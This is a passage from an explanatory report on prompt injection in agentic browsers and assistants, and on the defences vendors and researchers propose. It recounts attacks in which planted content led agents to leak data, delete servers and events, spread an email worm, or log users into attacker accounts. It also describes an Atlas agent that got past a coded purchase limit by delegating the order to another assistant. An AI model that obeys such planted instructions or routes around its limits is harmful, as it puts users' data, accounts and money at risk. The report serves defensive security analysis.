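The trifecta fits the Comet attacks exactly. It also explains why the worm, which had no way to address a message to the attacker, could embarrass people but not steal from them. But it does not cover harms in which no data leaks. When Gemini deleted calendar events or switched on a boiler, the attack needed only untrusted content and a tool that could change something. The same is true of an attack in Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, in which the Gemini agent in Chrome deleted live servers from the victim's Amazon cloud account. Blocking all outgoing messages would break the trifecta but leave the agent able to delete servers. The broader danger is untrusted content that can trigger any action the user would object to, of which sending out private data is only one.

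*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, covers more of these harms. The company attacked several agentic browsers and traced the problem to missing barriers between the agent and the sites it visits. It does not name the products because their vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. It analyzed what data enters the agent's conversation and where that data can go from there.

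| What the browser allows | What Trail of Bits made the agent do |
|---|---|
| Untrusted text enters the conversation | Tell the user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon |
| Untrusted text enters, and the agent can change the user's state on a website | Log the user into an account belonging to the attacker |
| Untrusted text enters, and the agent can send data out | Leak the conversation |
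| Untrusted text enters, and the agent can read logged-in sites and send data out | Leak personal data from those sites |

Stealing personal data from logged-in sites requires Willison's full trifecta, but logging the user into the attacker's account does not, because the agent needs no private data to do it. The user may then type something sensitive into that account.

Browsers have long had a barrier of this kind for ordinary web pages, the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. An agent, however, works across all the sites at once with the user's logins, as Cohen also argues in Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*. Trail of Bits wants to extend the policy to agents. Once a conversation contains material from one site, the agent could send requests only to that site, and once it contains material from several, it could send none. That would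 rule out much of what people want from an agentic browser, such as comparing prices in two shops and then placing an order.

Cohen emphasizes the model's confusion between requests and content more, while Trail of Bits emphasizes the missing barriers more. These explanations are compatible because the confusion does serious damage only where no barrier stops it. Trail of Bits reached its conclusion from its own evidence and has no stake in Zenity's products, although it also works in security.

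### Do attacks become likelier as models improve?

When Cohen writes that the ways to influence an agent multiply as it becomes more capable, a reader could easily conclude that attacks succeed more often against better models. That is a separate claim, and Zenity Labs asserts the growth without measuring it. The expected damage from prompt injection is roughly a product of three quantities:

expected damage = planted instructions read × share obeyed × average damage from each

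The Comet and OpenClaw attacks are evidence about the damage an attack can do, and Moltbook is evidence about how many agents a planted text can reach. This evidence doesn't establish whether agents are obeying a larger or smaller share of the planted instructions they read, but the total they obey can grow even while that share shrinks. For example, an agent that reads 100 planted instructions and obeys 1% of them obeys one. A better agent that obeys only 0.1%, but reads 2,000 because its owner trusts it with more work, obeys two.

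People seem willing to hand more work to agents. Fortune (2026) quotes Willison, who recognises OpenClaw's security problems, as saying that the value people get from "throwing caution to the wind is hard to ignore". Attackers may also try harder as agents become more useful, which is what OpenAI meant by calling its browser agent a higher-value target.

These studies give mixed evidence on how often agents obey injections. Agents running on recent models mostly ignored the simple injections in the Moltbook trials, and in the tests with injections from the open web, small open models obeyed several times as often as closed ones. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the email worm almost every time through all 20 steps, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell to 64%. A model that follows long instructions well may also follow an attacker's instructions well. Cohen and Donato write that changing the model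 behind OpenClaw would not materially change the outcome, but they report no comparison.

None of these studies ran the same attacks, with the same tools, on successive generations of a model. A fair test would do this and give the attacker many attempts, because a low success rate on the first attempt may not protect against an attacker who keeps trying. By Willison's standard, "99% is a failing grade" in application security.

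The effect of autonomy is just as hard to isolate, since none of the cases compares the same agent with and without supervision. Supervision may also protect users less than it appears to. Zenity reports that its attack on Claude in Chrome worked even in the mode where the agent asks before acting. When Willison tried Atlas on GitHub and an online banking site, the "Watch Mode" that was meant to pause the agent if he looked away did not start on either. Removing supervision that fails in these ways adds little risk.

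## What vendors, developers and users should do

Cohen's third claim is that vendors must limit agents in code instead of trusting the model's judgement. He and his colleagues at Zenity call such a limit a hard boundary, because it holds whatever the model decides. Soft boundaries, such as a classifier that looks for suspicious text or a standing instruction to ask the user before sending a message, work only if a model judges correctly. A cleverly written newsletter might get Dana's assistant to ignore an instruction to ask before sending email, but it can't make the assistant send email if the assistant has no means of doing so.

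### The defences proposed for Gemini

In the 2025 Gemini study, Nassi and colleagues proposed five measures that act before an attack does harm:

| Defence | How it works | Threats it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Context isolation | Each agent keeps what it has read to itself and passes only its result to the central model | Automatic agent and app invocation |
| Limits on chained actions | Only the central model can start another agent, and the user must approve each further tool that an agent uses in one run | Memory poisoning, tool misuse, automatic invocation |
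| Input and output checks | Fixed rules look for offensive words and for attempts to call another agent | Short-term context poisoning, automatic invocation |
| Confirmation after reading outside data | Once the assistant has read outside material, it cannot save facts or start other agents and apps unless the user agrees | Memory poisoning, automatic invocation |
| Comparing two runs | The program works out what the assistant would do with and without the outside data, and asks the user if the results differ | Short-term context poisoning, memory poisoning, automatic invocation |

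Context isolation is the clearest hard boundary of the five measures, but it isn't enough on its own. When a user asks about this week's meetings, the result has to include the meeting titles, so an attacker's planted title still reaches the central model. The other measures have to stop any harm that follows.

The input and output checks are also ordinary code. Nassi and colleagues consider rule-based checks like these simpler to build and harder to fool than machine-learning classifiers, although a list of offensive words catches only the words on it.

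Comparing two runs could catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but it would probably raise many false alarms. If Dana asks her assistant to add the cookery club's next class to her calendar, the assistant has to read the newsletter first, so the two runs would differ even though nobody has attacked her.

Nassi and colleagues also recommend that assistants tell users what they have done and offer a way to reverse it. Users could then close a window that an attacker opened, but they could not recall a leaked email. Because these measures come too late to prevent an attack, the researchers leave them out of their risk estimate.

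### How much risk would remain?

Residual risk is the risk that remains once defences are in place. To estimate it, Nassi and colleagues kept the impact grades from their original assessment and rescored likelihood (new scores in brackets). They assumed that an attacker would now need a cluster of GPUs (1), advanced expertise in AI (1), detailed knowledge of the defences (0) and several months of preparation (0). The attack could still happen at any time (3) and start from an everyday request (2).

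(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7/6 ≈ 1.17

Scores from 0.6 up to 1.2 count as "unlikely". Most of the attacks averaged 2.5 before, so this is a large drop. Six of the 14 threats fall to Medium, four to Low and four to Very Low.

The new scores are the paper's estimates of what an attacker would need. The paper reports no experiment in which anyone built the five defences and tried to get past them. The result is also fragile, because 1.17 is just under the cut-off. If an attacker needed three weeks instead of several months, the score for preparation time would be 1 instead of 0, the average would rise to 1.33 ("moderately likely"), and all six Medium threats would become High.

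Nassi and colleagues also gave every class of threat the same six scores, although some classes have more defences than others. Five measures protect against automatic invocation, but only one, the limit on chained actions, protects against tool misuse. It is hard to see why both would take an attacker months.

The estimate also depends on users. Nassi and colleagues considered a countdown that would give the user time to cancel an action, but they left it out of the calculation because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. Yet three of the five measures they did count end with a request for the user's approval.

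### From confirmation prompts to limits in code

By December 2025 OpenAI had advised people using its Atlas browser to stay logged out where possible, review confirmation requests carefully and give the agent specific instructions. In his reply for Zenity Labs, Cohen called all three sensible but seriously doubted that users would follow them.

Logging out makes the agent much safer, but then it can't manage email or pay bills, which are the tasks many people want an agent for. Specific instructions also help, but most users don't want "to write a security policy in prompt form".

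Cohen makes three arguments against confirmations. Atlas asked for them inconsistently, sometimes pausing before opening an embedded link and sometimes opening it straight away. People who see many requests stop reading them, as he says happens with Cursor, an AI programming tool. An attacker who has influenced the agent may also influence its request, so that the user approves something harmless and the agent does something else.

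The last objection is the strongest, because even an attentive user could approve the wrong action. But it applies only to confirmations that the model writes. A program could instead write the confirmation, showing the real recipient and the full text of a message just before sending it. Users could still click "accept" out of habit, but careful ones would have accurate information.

The December essay is mostly about whether users should carry this responsibility at all. In his 2026 posts, Cohen assigns it to the vendor. He had already co-signed a call for enforceable boundaries in October 2025, so his emphasis changed more than his view did.

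Cohen's model of a good fix is Perplexity's block on local file access in Comet, which stops the agent from opening local files regardless of the prompt but does not affect the user. In a March 2026 post for Zenity Labs, he praised Perplexity for "treating the Agentic Browser itself as an untrusted entity". Perplexity also made Comet's confirmation requirements stricter, which Cohen called a soft boundary but still an important step.

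Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity sent a patch for testing on 23 January 2026. Four days later, Zenity found that the patch blocked the route used in the attack but left another route to the same files open. Perplexity issued a second patch, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that it worked, 114 days after the first report.

A limit in code can be incomplete, but programmers can find the route it failed to block, close it and test that it stays closed. A classifier retrained on a wording it missed can still miss a different one.

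Cohen makes the strictest form of this demand in his August 2026 post on Atlas for Zenity Labs, where he writes that soft boundaries are "labels, not access controls" and that builders need "hard, deterministic, least-privilege limits in code". Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent summarising a newsletter, for example, could read that one message but could not search the mailbox or send anything.

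### What the Atlas study adds

Cohen's team got past the soft boundaries in Atlas. A coded limit stopped the agent from completing a purchase, but the agent asked another company's assistant to place the order, and it did.

Zenity reported this to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" in February, and SecurityWeek reported in August that there was no easy patch, because the browser is designed to read web pages and act on them. Atlas has since been shut down. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, OpenAI planned to close it on 9 August and move its agentic browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app. The study is therefore evidence about a design, and it does not establish how well the current app resists the same attacks.

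A hard limit on one agent therefore does not bind other agents. The limit in Atlas covered only the final click, but the user cared whether money left the account. Forbidding an employee to sign cheques does little good if the finance office pays whatever that employee requests. To prevent the loss, the limit has to apply where the payment happens. For example, the shop or bank could check with the customer directly, which the browser's maker cannot arrange alone.

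The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the way agents delegate work to one another can either contain weaknesses such as prompt injection or amplify them.

The Atlas result also weakens the 2025 estimate that getting past good defences would take GPUs and months of work. Cohen's team describes trial and error with ordinary web content and mentions no GPU cluster. If a laptop is enough, the equipment score rises from 1 to 3 and the average from 1.17 to 1.5, which again turns the six Medium threats into High ones. The comparison is indirect, because Cohen describes Atlas's defences as mostly classifiers, whereas Nassi and colleagues also assumed isolation and limits on chained actions. But vendors that rely mainly on classifiers should not expect the low residual risk calculated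 in the Gemini study.

OpenAI's own research gives the estimate some support. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, using as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that kind. The model found a successful attack in 84% of a set of test scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. Heavy computing clearly helps an attacker, but the human testers' successes show that it was not essential.

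### What hard limits cost

How much usefulness an agent loses from a hard limit depends on what the limit blocks. Comet loses little by blocking access to local files, because few people need a browser agent to search their hard drive, and those who want a file can open it themselves.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, is at the other extreme. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits or turns off features that an attacker could use to get data out of a conversation, including live web access, Agent Mode, Deep Research, live connections to other services and file downloads. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network. Users who turn on Lockdown Mode keep a capable chatbot but lose most of its agent features.

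Even then, the protection is partial. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* notes that the setting closes routes for stealing data but cannot stop the injections themselves, so a planted instruction could still distort an answer. The coded limits were also incomplete, as Comet's first patch had been. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the security company Check Point found that a flaw in another ChatGPT feature let data out despite Lockdown Mode. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

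The Gemini defences fall between these extremes. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to read the newsletter, add the next class to her calendar and email a friend about it. She would have to approve the calendar entry and the email, because the assistant had just read outside material. Two approval requests are tolerable, but twenty a day would bring back the habit of approving everything without reading it.

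Vendors can limit this drawback by reserving the strictest limits for actions that are rarely needed and hard to reverse. Changing a password manager's master password is a good candidate for an outright ban, while adding a calendar entry needs little more than a notice and an undo button. Cohen doesn't rank actions this way, but the impact grades in the Gemini study could be a starting point.

### Where OpenAI, Schneier and Bargury stand

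OpenAI agrees with Cohen that prompt injection will remain a problem. In the December 2025 post he was responding to, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". OpenAI's main response was to train the agent to resist successful attacks found by an automated attacker. The attacker generates an injection, tests it in a simulation, and revises it based on how the agent reacts.

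Cohen objected that training covers "what has already been seen", but that now looks too strong. With GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that attack success rates fell in test environments it had kept out of the attacker's training, and that the defending model lost none of its normal capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Training therefore has an advantage over hard limits, since it makes an agent safer without making it less useful.

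The figures for indirect injection, the kind Cohen studies, are less impressive. OpenAI reports over 97% accuracy on several of its benchmarks, so the failure rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 5% at a failure rate of 0.05%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reported that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct prompts.

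OpenAI has moved towards Cohen's view. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), the company says filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of the tests. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so the payment system caps the amount. OpenAI suggests that developers ask what controls a person in the agent's position would need, and build those.

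ChatGPT already has such a control. When the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate mechanism is meant to detect this and either block the transfer or show the user exactly what would be sent. This comes close to the kind of confirmation that would answer Cohen's strongest objection.

In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described its newer model GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol", but gave no figure. So OpenAI is pursuing both better models and coded limits. OpenAI and Cohen still disagree about defaults. OpenAI offers its strictest limits as an option that it says most users don't need, while Cohen wants hard limits built into every agent.

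Bruce Schneier, who is more pessimistic about a cure, wrote on Schneier on Security that "we need some new fundamental science of LLMs" before anyone can solve prompt injection, because there are infinitely many possible attacks. Cohen shares the diagnosis, but his remedy, a hard boundary, does not depend on that science. It blocks one outcome of an attack, however the attack is worded. Once Comet's agent cannot reach local files, no injected prompt can make it read them.

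Michael Bargury, Cohen's colleague at Zenity, takes nearly the same position as Cohen. "This is not a bug," he said of the Comet findings in a Zenity press release (2026). "It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." Cohen's advice that builders should assume an attacker will turn the agent against them follows from this. But Bargury's wording could suggest that nothing can be fixed, and according to the same press release, Perplexity had addressed the problem in its browser. A particular harm may therefore be preventable even if the underlying weakness is inherent.

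Not all vendors treat such findings as flaws to fix. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic classified Zenity's findings about Claude in Chrome as "informative", a label that bug-reporting programmes commonly use for reports that need no immediate fix.

### What is left for users

Cohen's advice to users is in tension with his criticism of OpenAI. In December he questioned whether it was sound to shift responsibility to users. The March post for Zenity Labs includes this advice to them: "Remember, it's your risk. Own it." In August he recommended giving an agentic browser only the access it needs for the task and watching it while it works, which is similar to the advice he had found unrealistic.

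Experience with older software supports his December position. OpenAI's security chief compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, which people had to learn to avoid. Willison replied that average users never really learned, and that the fight against malware has gone much better on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what any program can do.

Some of the advice is easier to follow than the rest. Watching an agent or checking every request takes constant attention, but a user can disconnect an email account or lock a password manager once and stay protected until the next time the agent needs it. Nassi and colleagues similarly recommend switching off every part of the assistant that the user does not need. Someone who only wants summaries of web pages can browse logged out with almost no inconvenience.
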